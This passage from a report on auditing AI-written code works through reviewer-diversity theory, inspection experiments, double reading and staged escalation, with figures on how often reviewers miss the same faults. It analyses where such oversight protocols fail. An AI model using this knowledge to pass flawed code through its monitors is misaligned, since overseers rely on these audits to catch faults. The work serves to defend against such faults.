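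Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to people who use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, because what is hard for someone using one method may be easy for someone using another. For a reviewer of kind A and a reviewer of kind B,

chance that both miss = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

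The covariance, Cov, is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if A's hard faults tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer faults than independence predicts.

Suppose reviewer A is the usual auditor, who finds 90% of easy faults and 30% of hard ones, and reviewer B finds 30% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. ("Easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for A.) Each has a recall of 0.6. The probability that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.07, whether the fault is easy (0.1 × 0.7) or hard (0.7 × 0.1). The pair's recall is therefore 0.93, compared with 0.75 for two reviewers like A and 0.84 if the reviewers' misses were independent. The covariance of their misses is −0.09. If B instead found 60% of each kind, the pair's recall would be exactly 0.84.

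B's value as a second reviewer depends on B's recall on the faults that A misses, and B's overall recall can be a poor guide to this. A reviewer who found half of the hard faults and none of the easy ones would have an overall recall of only 0.25. Pairing this reviewer with A would still raise recall to 0.775, more than adding a second reviewer like A would. An organisation that picks its second reviewer by general ability might never consider such a candidate.

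Littlewood and colleagues (2000) had data from a railway signalling experiment that show differences of this kind. Researchers gave computer science students the same basic course in signalling, then trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. Everyone examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight known faults modelled on ones found at real contractors. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

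Some faults were hard for one group to find and easy for the other. One got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another got past 78% of the checkers but only 19% of the testers. From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of the faults both people in a pair would miss.

| Pair | Faults both miss | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
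| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Pairs of the same kind missed more faults than independence predicts, and the mixed pair missed slightly fewer. Replacing one of two checkers with a tester improved the pair even though testers were the weaker group, missing 48% of faults on average compared with 43% for checkers. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over the independence prediction came from one of the two programs. On the other, it missed 19.9% of faults, slightly more than the predicted 19.4% but still fewer than either same-kind pair.

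Nobody in the experiment worked in pairs. The figures are based on individual results and on the assumption that two people working separately would not affect each other. They also come from students and only 16 faults. Experiments that put several human reviewers on the same code test more directly what another person adds.

Using auditors with different methods may be the most promising way to diversify an audit of AI-written code, since the types of defect that reviewers usually missed in Chromium OS are hard to find by reading the change alone. An organisation could have one auditor read the change while another runs it and tries unusual inputs, such as a negative number of vacation days. The auditors could also differ in expertise. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider the theory a good reason to have people with different expertise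 review a system's requirements, and the same reasoning applies to code. Someone who knows cryptography would recognise MD5 as a fault, while someone who knows the application might notice that an employee can read another's records.

Giving auditors different instructions is the cheapest option but perhaps the least reliable. The organisation could tell one auditor to concentrate on how the program checks input and another to concentrate on who can access what. But checklists brought no significant gain in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, so two people with the same training and different checklists may still miss the same faults. Narrow instructions could also lower an auditor's recall outside the assigned area, so the organisation would need to make sure that somebody covers each area well.

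### What the theory does not guarantee

A theorem shows that if two reviewers of kind A would together miss as many faults as two of kind B, one of each would miss fewer, provided the two kinds find different faults difficult. A similar result covers larger groups, under stronger assumptions of the same sort. For example, five reviews using three methods are better divided two, two and one than three, one and one.

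Littlewood and colleagues (2000) expect that the condition about equal pairs will seldom hold unless someone arranges it, for example by giving the weaker method more time. Otherwise, a mixed pair can do worse than two reviewers of the better kind, even if the covariance is negative, because the weaker reviewer finds too little.

The best combination also depends on the mix of faults. A quarter of the faults in the railway experiment involved labels for parts of a train's route, and testers found these more easily than checkers did. Littlewood and colleagues estimated that if such faults made up half of the total, two testers would miss 19.2% of all faults, and a tester paired with a checker would miss 19.4%. But their estimate treats all faults within a class as equally hard to find, which understates how many faults two reviewers of the same kind would miss. With the miss rates for individual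 faults, two testers would miss about 23% and the mixed pair still about 19%. On those figures, two testers would miss fewer faults than the mixed pair only if route-label faults made up more than about 63% of the total. An organisation whose AI system keeps making one kind of mistake could be in that position, and should then choose reviewers who are good at finding that kind.

Diversity can be harmful under a majority rule. If three specialists each find 90% of the faults in their own field and none in the other two, and each field has the same number of faults, their combined recall is 0.9 under the any-flag rule but zero under a majority rule, because no fault gets two flags. Three specialists in the same field would reach 0.32 under that rule. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix when two out of three must agree. An organisation that deliberately picks different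 reviewers should therefore act on a single flag, at least when a reviewer flags a fault in his or her own field.

The theory describes averages over a pool of reviewers, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but Littlewood and colleagues (2001) note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also warn against assuming a negative covariance, because they saw no justification for it in any real project that builds several versions of a program. The outlook for fault finding is better in the 2000 paper, because people can pick methods that are known to target different faults. An organisation still has to measure the overlap, and its normal records alone aren't enough because they don't include the faults that everybody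 missed. Coincident misses also distort estimates that use the overlap between reviewers' findings.

This theory leaves out false alarms. In the models, every reported fault is real, and the railway analysis counts only the real faults people missed. Reviewers who find different things suspicious will probably also raise false alarms on different changes. If so, the mixed pair with a recall of 0.93 would stop nearly the full 19% of sound changes, while two similar reviewers, whose false alarms overlap more, would stop somewhat fewer.

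## What adding reviewers has achieved in practice

In experiments with students and with professionals, two reviewers or teams found more faults than one, but the results differ on how much further reviewers add. Among students searching a document for planted faults, nine teams found more than twice as many as one team. At a telephone equipment company, four professional reviewers found no more defects in code than two.

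### Nine teams and one requirements document

Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed in *N-Fold Inspection* that several teams should separately inspect the same requirements document, which is written before the program and sets out what it must do. The members of each team read the document alone and then meet to pool their findings. A moderator combines the teams' reports and removes duplicates. A fault counts as found if any team reports it, which is the any-flag rule applied to teams instead of single reviewers.

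Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine teams six hours to find the faults planted in a document describing a railway control system. Each team consisted of three final-year students. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, reports that a single team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%.

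The additional teams closed about 66% of the gap between one team and a perfect inspection. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) points out that the teams would have found 98% of the defects if their misses had been independent. Three or four independent teams could have found the 78% that the teams actually found. The paper attributes the shortfall to the students' nearly identical training and shared inspection method.

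Kantorowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment with two shorter documents, one for a costume shop's stock and customer records and one for an automatic missile launcher. They also compared final-year students with students who had taken only two basic programming courses. The table adds the results expected if reviewers' findings were independent, and how much of the gap was closed.

| Document and students | Teams | One team found | All teams found | Independence predicts | Gap closed |
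|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, final year | 9 | 35% | 78% | 98% | 0.66 |
| Costume shop, final year (average of three experiments) | 7 | 39% | 83% | 97% | 0.73 |
| Missile launcher, final year | 8 | 36% | 76% | 97% | 0.63 |
| Costume shop, beginners | 8 | 23% | 62% | 88% | 0.51 |
| Missile launcher, beginners | 7 | 20% | 59% | 79% | 0.48 |

The pattern hardly changes from one document to another, but it does change with the inspectors' training. Seven or eight teams of beginners found about 60% of the faults. Under a model that Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted to their data, one team of final-year students would find 36% of the faults, two teams 50%, three teams 58% and four teams 62%. The model assumes that a team finds the most obvious fault with probability 0.9, that this probability falls linearly from fault to fault (a simple version of the difficulty function), and that some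 faults are too hard for any team to find. Three or four better-trained teams would therefore do about as well as seven or eight teams of beginners.

In the only comparison of time limits, final-year teams with 40 minutes for the costume shop document did about as well as teams with 20. In the 20-minute experiment, every team missed the same three of the 18 faults, and no fault was found by all seven teams.

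The model treats such unfound faults as undiscoverable, which puts the ceiling on detection at about 80% for final-year students and 60% for beginners. Seven to nine teams are too few to support that conclusion. A fault that each team has a 10% chance of finding would escape seven teams nearly half the time, and more teams might well find it. For an organisation that can assign only two or three auditors to each change, though, such a fault is almost as bad as one that nobody can find.

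The later teams in the railway experiment found new faults much more slowly. If every team used its full six hours, the first spent 18 person-hours finding 35% of the faults, or about half an hour per percentage point. The other eight spent 144 person-hours adding 43 points, or about 3.4 hours per point. The extra time may still be worthwhile when a single missed fault could cause a collision.

Each of these percentages is the recall of a three-person team that also held a meeting, not of one person. Kantorowitz and colleagues counted only planted faults, so the experiments give no false-alarm rate. The inspectors also knew that the document contained faults, whereas an auditor reading a queue of mostly sound changes does not know whether any given change contains one.

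### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied professional developers at Lucent Technologies over 18 months as they wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) for a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly assigned each of 88 pieces of code, about 300 lines on average, to an inspection arrangement and drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

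The arrangements varied in three ways. Each team had one, two or four reviewers besides the code's author. Either one team inspected the code, or two teams inspected it in separate sessions. With two teams, the author either fixed the defects found in the first session before the second began or left all repairs until the end. As in the student experiments, reviewers first read the code alone and then met.

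| Arrangement | Inspections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One team of one | 7 | Dropped because it found too few defects |
| One team of two | 26 | Kept |
| One team of four (the company's usual practice) | 13 | Kept |
| Two teams of one, no repair in between | 18 | Kept |
| Two teams of two, no repair in between | 15 | Kept |
| Two teams of one, repair in between | 5 | Dropped because it disrupted authors' schedules without finding more |
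| Two teams of two, repair in between | 4 | Dropped for the same reason, and because it took twice as long |

The developers worried that a bad inspection arrangement might endanger a real product, and the researchers agreed in advance to stop any that proved ineffective or too costly. They dropped three at the start of 1995. Programmers complained that repairing their code between sessions felt like doing the work twice. When teams had two reviewers, repairing code between sessions also led to a median wait of 20 working days between the request for an inspection and the end of the meeting, compared with 10 for the other arrangements.

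In their abstract, Porter and colleagues report that the arrangements had no significant effect on how many defects the reviewers found. But their detailed comparisons show that single reviewers did worse than teams of two or four, while teams of two and four did not differ. Two people in separate sessions also did better than one person, and about as well as two people in the same session.

The evidence against using a single reviewer comes from seven inspections, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than the usual 5%. Single-reviewer inspections took place only in the first part of the experiment, and reviewers found more defects per line in the project's early months, for reasons that had little to do with how the inspections were arranged. This timing should have made single reviewers look better than they were, which makes the result against them more convincing.

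Effort rose with the total number of reviewers, whether they met in one session or two. Inspections took a median of 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, or six to seven person-hours for a typical piece of code. Going from two reviewers to four therefore took much more working time without any measurable gain.

### Why four reviewers did no better than two

The Lucent data give only weak support to the obvious explanation, that reviewers missed the same defects. The median overlap between reviewers' lists of defects was zero in teams of two and teams of four. The lists would have overlapped if the third and fourth reviewers had merely repeated what the first two found. Reviewers in the larger teams also found about as many defects each as those in the smaller ones, so four reviewers should together find about twice as many as two.

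Porter and colleagues suspect that teams lost some of the gain from adding reviewers in their meetings. Larger teams rejected a larger share of the issues their members had reported, and some of the rejected issues may have been real defects. Teams of four also found no more new defects in their meetings than teams of two.

The experiment could also have missed a benefit by chance. Reviewers found a median of 12 defects per 1,000 lines, or between three and four in a typical inspection. According to the model from the student experiments, going from two teams to four raises the number of faults found by about 23%. At Lucent, that would have been less than one more defect per inspection. Teams of four did 13 inspections, and the code varied widely in quality, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small.

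The researchers had run simulations to check how small a difference they could detect, and concluded that five inspections per arrangement might be enough. But the simulated code averaged 53 to 107 defects per 1,000 lines. Either the real code had far fewer, and the simulations were too optimistic, or the reviewers missed most of its defects.

Porter and colleagues did not know how many defects the code contained, so they could count only the defects found per 1,000 lines. They could not tell whether a low count meant poor reviewing or good code. They tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but abandoned the method because the lists often had nothing in common. The student experiments used planted faults, so the total was known and their percentages measure recall, though only for invented faults.

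The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Schneider and colleagues went from three people to 27 and counted known faults in a document that had many. Porter and colleagues went from one person to four and counted whatever the reviewers found in working code. Over the range that both cover, a second reading helps. The Lucent experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from a third and fourth reviewer, but it gives an organisation no reason to count on one.

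The study also gives reason to doubt that separating reviewers is enough by itself. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four, or even one team of two, although nobody served on both teams and the code's author received both sets of findings. Porter and colleagues concluded that large improvements would have to come from better techniques for finding defects, because rearranging people had achieved so little.

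The 2025 experiment on nuclear power software offers some support for that conclusion. Twenty-three students from various subjects inspected requirements documents using either a checklist or a tool that runs a model of the requirements and shows how it behaves. Mixing the two techniques improved a team's results, but mixing students from different subjects made no significant difference. This fits the railway signalling experiment, in which people who read code and people who ran it missed different faults. However, the model-based technique had outperformed checklists in an earlier experiment, so a mixed team's advantage over a team with only checklists might come from the better technique rather than the mixture.

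### Why records from real projects mislead

Field studies cover far more code than experiments can, but ordinary projects don't assign reviewers at random. Field studies of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, have produced opposite results.

di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, examined 71 Chromium reviews in which someone had raised a genuine security problem. More than two reviewers took part in 39 of them (55%), and the paper treats this as initial evidence that more reviewers find more security flaws. But it gives no comparable figure for reviews that missed a flaw, or for reviews in general. If 55% of all reviews of similar changes had more than two reviewers, the number would show no benefit at all.

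In 29 of the 39 larger reviews, one of the two main reviewers required by the project's rules found the flaw. Optional reviewers found it in seven, and security experts called in by a colleague found it in three. The additional people directly accounted for 10 of the 39 finds, although their questions may have helped the main reviewers. Suspected flaws may also have made the reviews larger, rather than larger reviews exposing more flaws. A reviewer who already feels uneasy about a change is more likely to invite an expert, and a long argument about security attracts other developers.

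A much larger analysis of the same project covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after adjusting for file size. By itself, this correlation doesn't show that additional reviewers make code less safe.

A simpler explanation is that risky code gets more reviewers. Suppose a project makes 1,000 routine changes and 1,000 risky ones, and 1% of the routine changes and 10% of the risky ones are seriously flawed. One reviewer catches 60% of the flaws and two catch 75%, whether the change is routine or risky. The project assigns a second reviewer to 200 of the routine changes and 800 of the risky ones.

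| | Changes | Flawed | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 (800 routine, 200 risky) | 28 | 11.2 |
| Two reviewers | 1,000 (200 routine, 800 risky) | 82 | 20.5 |

Nearly twice as many flaws got through in the changes with two reviewers, even though the second reviewer is useful on every one of them. An analyst who could separate routine changes from risky ones would see the benefit. File size only partly separates them, because short code that handles passwords can be riskier than long code that draws buttons.

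The same bias may affect the result of Paul and colleagues, who found no significant link between the number of reviewers and whether they caught a security defect in Chromium OS. If harder changes drew more reviewers, the difficulty of those changes could have masked a real benefit from adding reviewers.

*SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports another correlation, found by Thompson and colleagues, between higher review coverage and fewer security vulnerabilities in software projects. Coverage is how much of the code gets reviewed, so the finding supports auditing more changes, not assigning more auditors to each one. It may also be biased in the opposite direction, because a project careful enough to review everything probably takes other precautions too.

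In the large Chromium analysis, files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Projects presumably assign such reviewers to their riskiest code, which should make the association look weaker than the real effect. Together with the difference between beginners and final-year students, this suggests that an organisation should consider the second auditor's experience before paying for a third.

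### What people do when they know someone else is checking

The calculations for two reviewers assume that each works as hard as they would alone, but people often don't. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists several problems with inspection meetings, including free-riding, in which one person leaves the work to others. Some people go along with the majority, and others keep quiet about a doubt because it might sound stupid. Auditors who never meet can fall into similar habits if they know somebody else will read the same change.

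A fairly small loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second auditor. In the invented queue, one auditor has a recall of 0.60 and two have 0.75. If each relies on the other, reads only two in three changes properly and approves the rest without proper review, each auditor's recall falls to 0.40. If each skips changes at random, independently of the other, the pair's recall is 0.60, the same as that of one auditor who reads everything properly. If both skip the same third of the queue, perhaps the longest and dullest changes, the pair's recall is 0.50, which is worse than that of a single attentive auditor.

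Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. It occurs in work that resembles auditing, where people watch for rare failures. In a 2018 experiment on monitoring automated systems, Dietlind Cymek found that people who shared the task with a partner checked the system less than people who worked alone. The size of the effect among code auditors is unknown. They are professionals whose names appear on their verdicts, which should reduce it, but they also review long runs of sound changes, which gives them reason to assume that the other auditor will catch any flaw.

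In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against relying on redundancy, arguing that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. Guards may shirk because they expect others to be alert. They also share weaknesses, and each new guard is one more insider who might help a thief. Managers and staff who feel well protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

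Sagan's last point applies to an audit even if both auditors work hard. In the invented case, if 80% of flawed changes reach the queue, one auditor catches 48% of all flawed changes and adding a second raises that to 60%. But an organisation that feels safer might shorten the queue to recover some of the cost of the second auditor. If only 64% of flawed changes then reached an auditor, the share caught would fall back to 48%, even though the team's recall on the changes it reviewed would still look better than before.

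He explains how redundancy can fail, but not how often it does. At Lucent, two reviewers did better than one even though each knew about the other, so any drop in effort cancelled at most part of the benefit of adding a second reviewer.

### Double checks in medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. The evidence that this prevents errors is weak, since there are few trials and their results are mixed. One problem is that the second check is often not independent. The first nurse may read out the drug and dose, and the second then confirms what they just heard. A nurse who hears the dose first is unlikely to notice a mistake in the calculation.

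Auditors can fall into the same habit. A second auditor who sees a colleague's approval on a change, or a note that the database code looks fine, may only glance at that code, even though the organisation's records would show two audits.

Adding reviewers has worked better in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and when they disagree, a third reader or a discussion usually settles whether to call the woman back. Double reading generally finds more cancers than single reading. Settling disagreements this way can also avoid many of the false alarms that would result from calling back every woman whom either reader flags.

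The experiment by Evans and colleagues helps explain why a second radiologist is useful. Each cancer that specialists had missed in the clinic was found by at least one reader in the laboratory, so many of the misses were lapses that another specialist could correct. A second developer would help less with the negative-number fault in the code-review experiments, because most developers missed it even after a warning.

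Mammogram readers also work under different conditions from most people who double-check each other's work. Both readers are trained for this one task, and each can reach a full verdict from the images without the other's help. Some programmes let the second reader see the first one's opinion, which saves time but makes the second reading less independent. The benefit of double reading does not show that two code auditors would do as well, because a mammogram contains most of what a reader needs, while judging a code change may require knowledge of a large program.

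### Keeping two auditors independent

The simplest safeguard is for each auditor to record a verdict before seeing the other's decision, comments or highlighted lines. A moderator can then combine the findings, as in the student experiments. Separate audits need not delay a change. At Lucent, two sessions took no longer than one unless the second team had to wait for repaired code, and an organisation can avoid that wait by giving both auditors the same version at the same time.

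Whether auditors should meet afterwards is less clear. At Lucent, 30% of the defects in a typical inspection first came up in the meeting. In other research, that share ranged from 5% to 25%, and in an experiment with graduate students, the meetings lost about as many defects as they gained. An organisation could keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss by letting auditors add flags in a meeting but not remove them. To clear a flagged change, someone would have to show that the suspected fault isn't there, for instance by running the code, rather than just persuade the other auditors.

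This rule could create a lot of work. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers at Lucent noted while reading alone turned out to be real defects, and many of the others concerned style. Auditors who flag only serious faults should raise fewer false alarms, but somebody still has to investigate every flag.

To discourage auditors from relying on each other, an organisation could assign a second auditor to a random part of the queue without saying which part. Every auditor would then have to treat each change as though nobody else would read it. If half of the invented queue received a second audit, average recall would be about 0.68, and auditing would take 300 hours instead of the 400 needed for a full second audit. The two auditors should take the changes in different orders, so that they don't both reach the same ones when they are tired.

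This kind of secrecy works only if auditors also answer for their own misses. When two people approve a faulty change, each can blame the other. When only one flags it, the other's miss may go unnoticed because the fault was still caught. Recording each auditor's verdict separately makes that miss visible.

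## Staged escalation from cheap checks to specialists

Most changes in an audit queue are sound, so most of the time in a second full reading goes to code with nothing wrong in it. Under staged escalation, a cheaper reviewer reads the whole queue and passes only the doubtful changes to a more expert or better-resourced one. This can save a lot of reviewing time, but the second reviewer never sees the changes that the first one clears, and some of those may be flawed.

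In the first stage, the trusted model fills the audit queue. A general reviewer, who could be any competent developer, then reads each queued change and the code around it. The reviewer only has to decide whether there is enough time to rule out a fault, not prove that one exists. If there isn't, the reviewer sends the change to a specialist with a note on what looked wrong. The specialist, who knows the application or a field such as cryptography well, has hours to run the program and try unusual inputs, and then decides whether to stop the change or release it.

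Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, have long worked in tiers. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, tier 2 investigate incidents, and tier 3 hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes tier 1 analysts as typically junior and relatively inexperienced. The least experienced analysts therefore make the sorting decisions that nobody above them reviews.

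### Why recall multiplies from stage to stage

If the organisation stops a change only when every stage flags it, then

recall of the chain = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

*r*₁ is the first stage's recall, and each later *r* is that stage's recall on the flawed changes that all earlier stages flagged. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a stage cannot raise overall recall. Three stages that each find 90% of the faults they receive have an overall recall of 73%. This is the same as the unanimity rule, except that later reviewers read only what earlier ones flagged.

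*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this effect in attack detection. The automated layers detect 98.4% of attacks, and an analyst recognises 90% of the real attacks among the alerts they review. The system detects 97.1% of attacks when the analyst has time for only 12% of the alerts, but 88.5% when the analyst reviews them all. Reviewing every alert also lowers the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%. These figures are calculated and depend on the system acting on every unreviewed alert. If it ignored those alerts, a shortage of analysts would reduce detection.

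Suppose the general reviewer spends half an hour on each change in the invented queue of 8 flawed and 192 sound changes, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. (The invented auditor would have about the same recall at that false-alarm rate, but with an hour per change.) On average, the reviewer escalates 64 changes, of which 6.4 are flawed. A specialist with a recall of 0.9 then spends three hours on each escalated change.

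The combined recall is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the work takes 100 + 192 = 292 hours. If the specialist read all 200 changes, recall would be 0.9 and the work would take 600 hours. The chain closes 30% of the gap between the single auditor's recall of 0.6 and perfect recall, and the specialist alone closes 75%. The trusted model sent only 8 of the 10 flawed changes to the queue, so the chain catches 58% of all flawed changes and the specialist alone catches 72%.

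The specialist reduces false alarms but does not raise the chain's recall. Stopping every change the general reviewer flags would give a recall of 0.8, but would also stop 58 sound changes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the specialist cuts those 58 to about 6, but also releases 0.64 flawed changes on average. The chain finds more flawed changes than the single auditor only because the specialist's check lets the general reviewer flag changes on weak evidence.

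The general reviewer's threshold for flagging code therefore matters a great deal. The table varies this threshold and keeps the reviewer's skill fixed, as in the signal detection model.

| General reviewer's false-alarm rate | General reviewer's recall | Changes sent up | Total hours | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 24 | 172 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 44 | 232 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 64 | 292 | 0.72 |
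| 0.50 | 0.89 | 103 | 409 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 181 | 642 | 0.89 |
| No general reviewer | – | 200 | 600 | 0.90 |

A general reviewer who flags code as sparingly as an ordinary auditor makes the chain perform worse than that auditor working alone. But if the reviewer escalates nearly everything, the process costs more than sending all the code straight to specialists.

### When the stages are not independent

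Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 gives the combined recall only if the specialist finds the same share of the flawed changes passed on by the general reviewer as of all flawed changes. This would be true if the two reviewers' misses were independent. If the same faults are hard for both, the general reviewer misses some of the hard ones, so they never reach the specialist, who then finds a larger share of the rest. For example, if half the faults are easy and both reviewers find all of those, while the general reviewer finds 60% of the hard ones and the specialist 80%, their average recalls are 0.8 and 0.9, but the combined recall is 0.74 rather than 0.72.

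Coincident misses therefore harm a chain slightly less than independent ones do, but they are the main problem under the any-flag rule. A specialist who is best at finding the faults that the general reviewer overlooks is valuable as a second reader but partly wasted at the top of a chain. If this specialist finds every hard fault and 80% of the easy ones, combined recall falls to 0.70.

With average recalls of 0.8 and 0.9, the combined recall must lie between 0.70 and 0.80, however much the faults the two reviewers catch overlap. But this holds only if the specialist reads a change the same way whether or not somebody has flagged it. The general reviewer's notes may influence the specialist. Faults are also more common among the changes that reach the specialist, where 10% are flawed compared with 4% of the queue, which could make the specialist more willing to flag.

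### What should send a change upward

The general reviewer's suspicion is the obvious trigger for escalating code to a specialist, but it won't catch code that the general reviewer wrongly passes. The organisation therefore needs a second trigger, such as a very high suspicion score from the trusted model.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of staged escalation in breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI results. Mammograms above a set AI risk score then went to a consensus meeting of radiologists, even if both readers had cleared them. Adding the AI model as a third reader worked better than ordinary double reading.

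In the invented case, the general reviewer clears 136 changes, of which 1.6 are flawed on average. Suppose the specialist also reads the 14 of these with the highest scores, which takes 42 hours. If those 14 include half of the flawed changes, the specialist catches another 0.72 flawed changes on average, and combined recall rises from 0.72 to 0.81. The benefit depends on whether the model gives high scores to changes with faults that people overlook.

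A reviewer's uncertainty is another possible trigger. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built such a system for AI judges, whose task was to predict which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The thresholds come from a few hundred cases that people have already judged, and aim to ensure that

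P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreements the user will tolerate. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step, as long as an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate stays below α. It should meet the target in at least 90% of repeated uses.

Whether the chain meets its target depends heavily on how it measures confidence. In a test on real conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85% agreement, a chain that used the models' stated probabilities without adjustment met the target in only 0.3% of 1,000 runs, because the models were badly overconfident. Jung and colleagues therefore queried each model several times, showing it different examples of people's judgements each time, and measured confidence by how well its answers agreed. With this measure and calibrated thresholds, the chain met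 the target in 91% of runs. It gave a verdict on 63% of cases, and the strongest model, GPT-4, made only 17.5% of those verdicts.

GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when judging every case. With a target of 80% agreement and one query per model, the chain judged 78% of cases for about a fifth of the cost of sending everything to GPT-4. Repeated queries use up much of the saving. With a target of 85% and five queries per model, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4 once per case.

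An organisation could calibrate a code-auditing chain in this way, but the guarantee would mean less because it covers the share of verdicts that are right. In a queue with 4% flawed changes, a judge that approved everything would be right 96% of the time. The organisation would have to calibrate on flawed changes separately, and 500 changes from such a queue would contain only about 20. The guarantee also counts a verdict as right when it agrees with human reviewers, so approving a change with a fault that most reviewers miss would count as correct.

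Human reviewers can be confidently wrong too. The participant in the 2022 code-review experiment who considered MD5 and judged it a good choice would probably not have asked for help. Still, letting reviewers answer "unsure" as well as "flag" or "clear" adds little work, and it should catch some cases where they know they lack the necessary knowledge.

In breast screening with double reading, disagreement between the two reviewers is the usual trigger for escalation. This trigger needs no measure of confidence, but it doesn't escalate code when both reviewers miss the fault.

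Suppose two of the ordinary auditors each spend an hour on every change in the invented queue. Both flag 45% of the flawed changes, only one flags another 30%, and neither flags the remaining 25%. The organisation stops the changes both flag and sends those only one flags to the specialist. If the specialist finds 90% of the flaws among those, recall is again 0.72. But the work takes about 511 hours, compared with 292 for the chain, because the first two readings alone take 400.

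The value of a lone flag also depends on which reviewer or tool raised it. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three automatic methods on 74,909 security alerts that analysts had already judged. About half of the alerts were real threats. Among alerts that only one method flagged, 95% were real threats for one method, 89% for another and 29% for the third. Escalating every disagreement would have wasted much of the analysts' time on the third method's flags. These alerts formed only 503 distinct patterns, and real threats were far more common than serious faults are in a code queue, so the percentages are weak evidence about auditing code.

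Random sampling of cleared changes is a poor way to catch faults. A specialist who chose 14 of the 136 cleared changes at random instead of by score would catch 0.15 flawed changes on average. But random sampling doesn't depend on anybody's suspicion, confidence or disagreement, so it can reveal a kind of fault that all the other triggers overlook. It also gives general reviewers a reason to take care over changes they expect to clear.

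### Breast screening with an AI model as the first stage

The best evidence for staged review comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every image. In the other group, an AI model first scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

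*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. They are the closest equivalent in screening to the faults an auditor misses. The detection and workload figures in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

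| Outcome | AI model, then one or two readers | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI model, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not establish that the rate fell. The researchers set out to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher, and they did. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

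Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and it rose mostly because screening found more cancers. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help the women, but the effect on cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms soon was smaller than one would expect from the sensitivity figures.

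The AI model in MASAI could not clear anybody on its own. A low score still led to one human reading, so the product rule did not apply to the model's mistakes. That safeguard seems important because, in the cohort studied in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers radiologists had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, but the model also appears to have difficulty with many of the cases that people miss.

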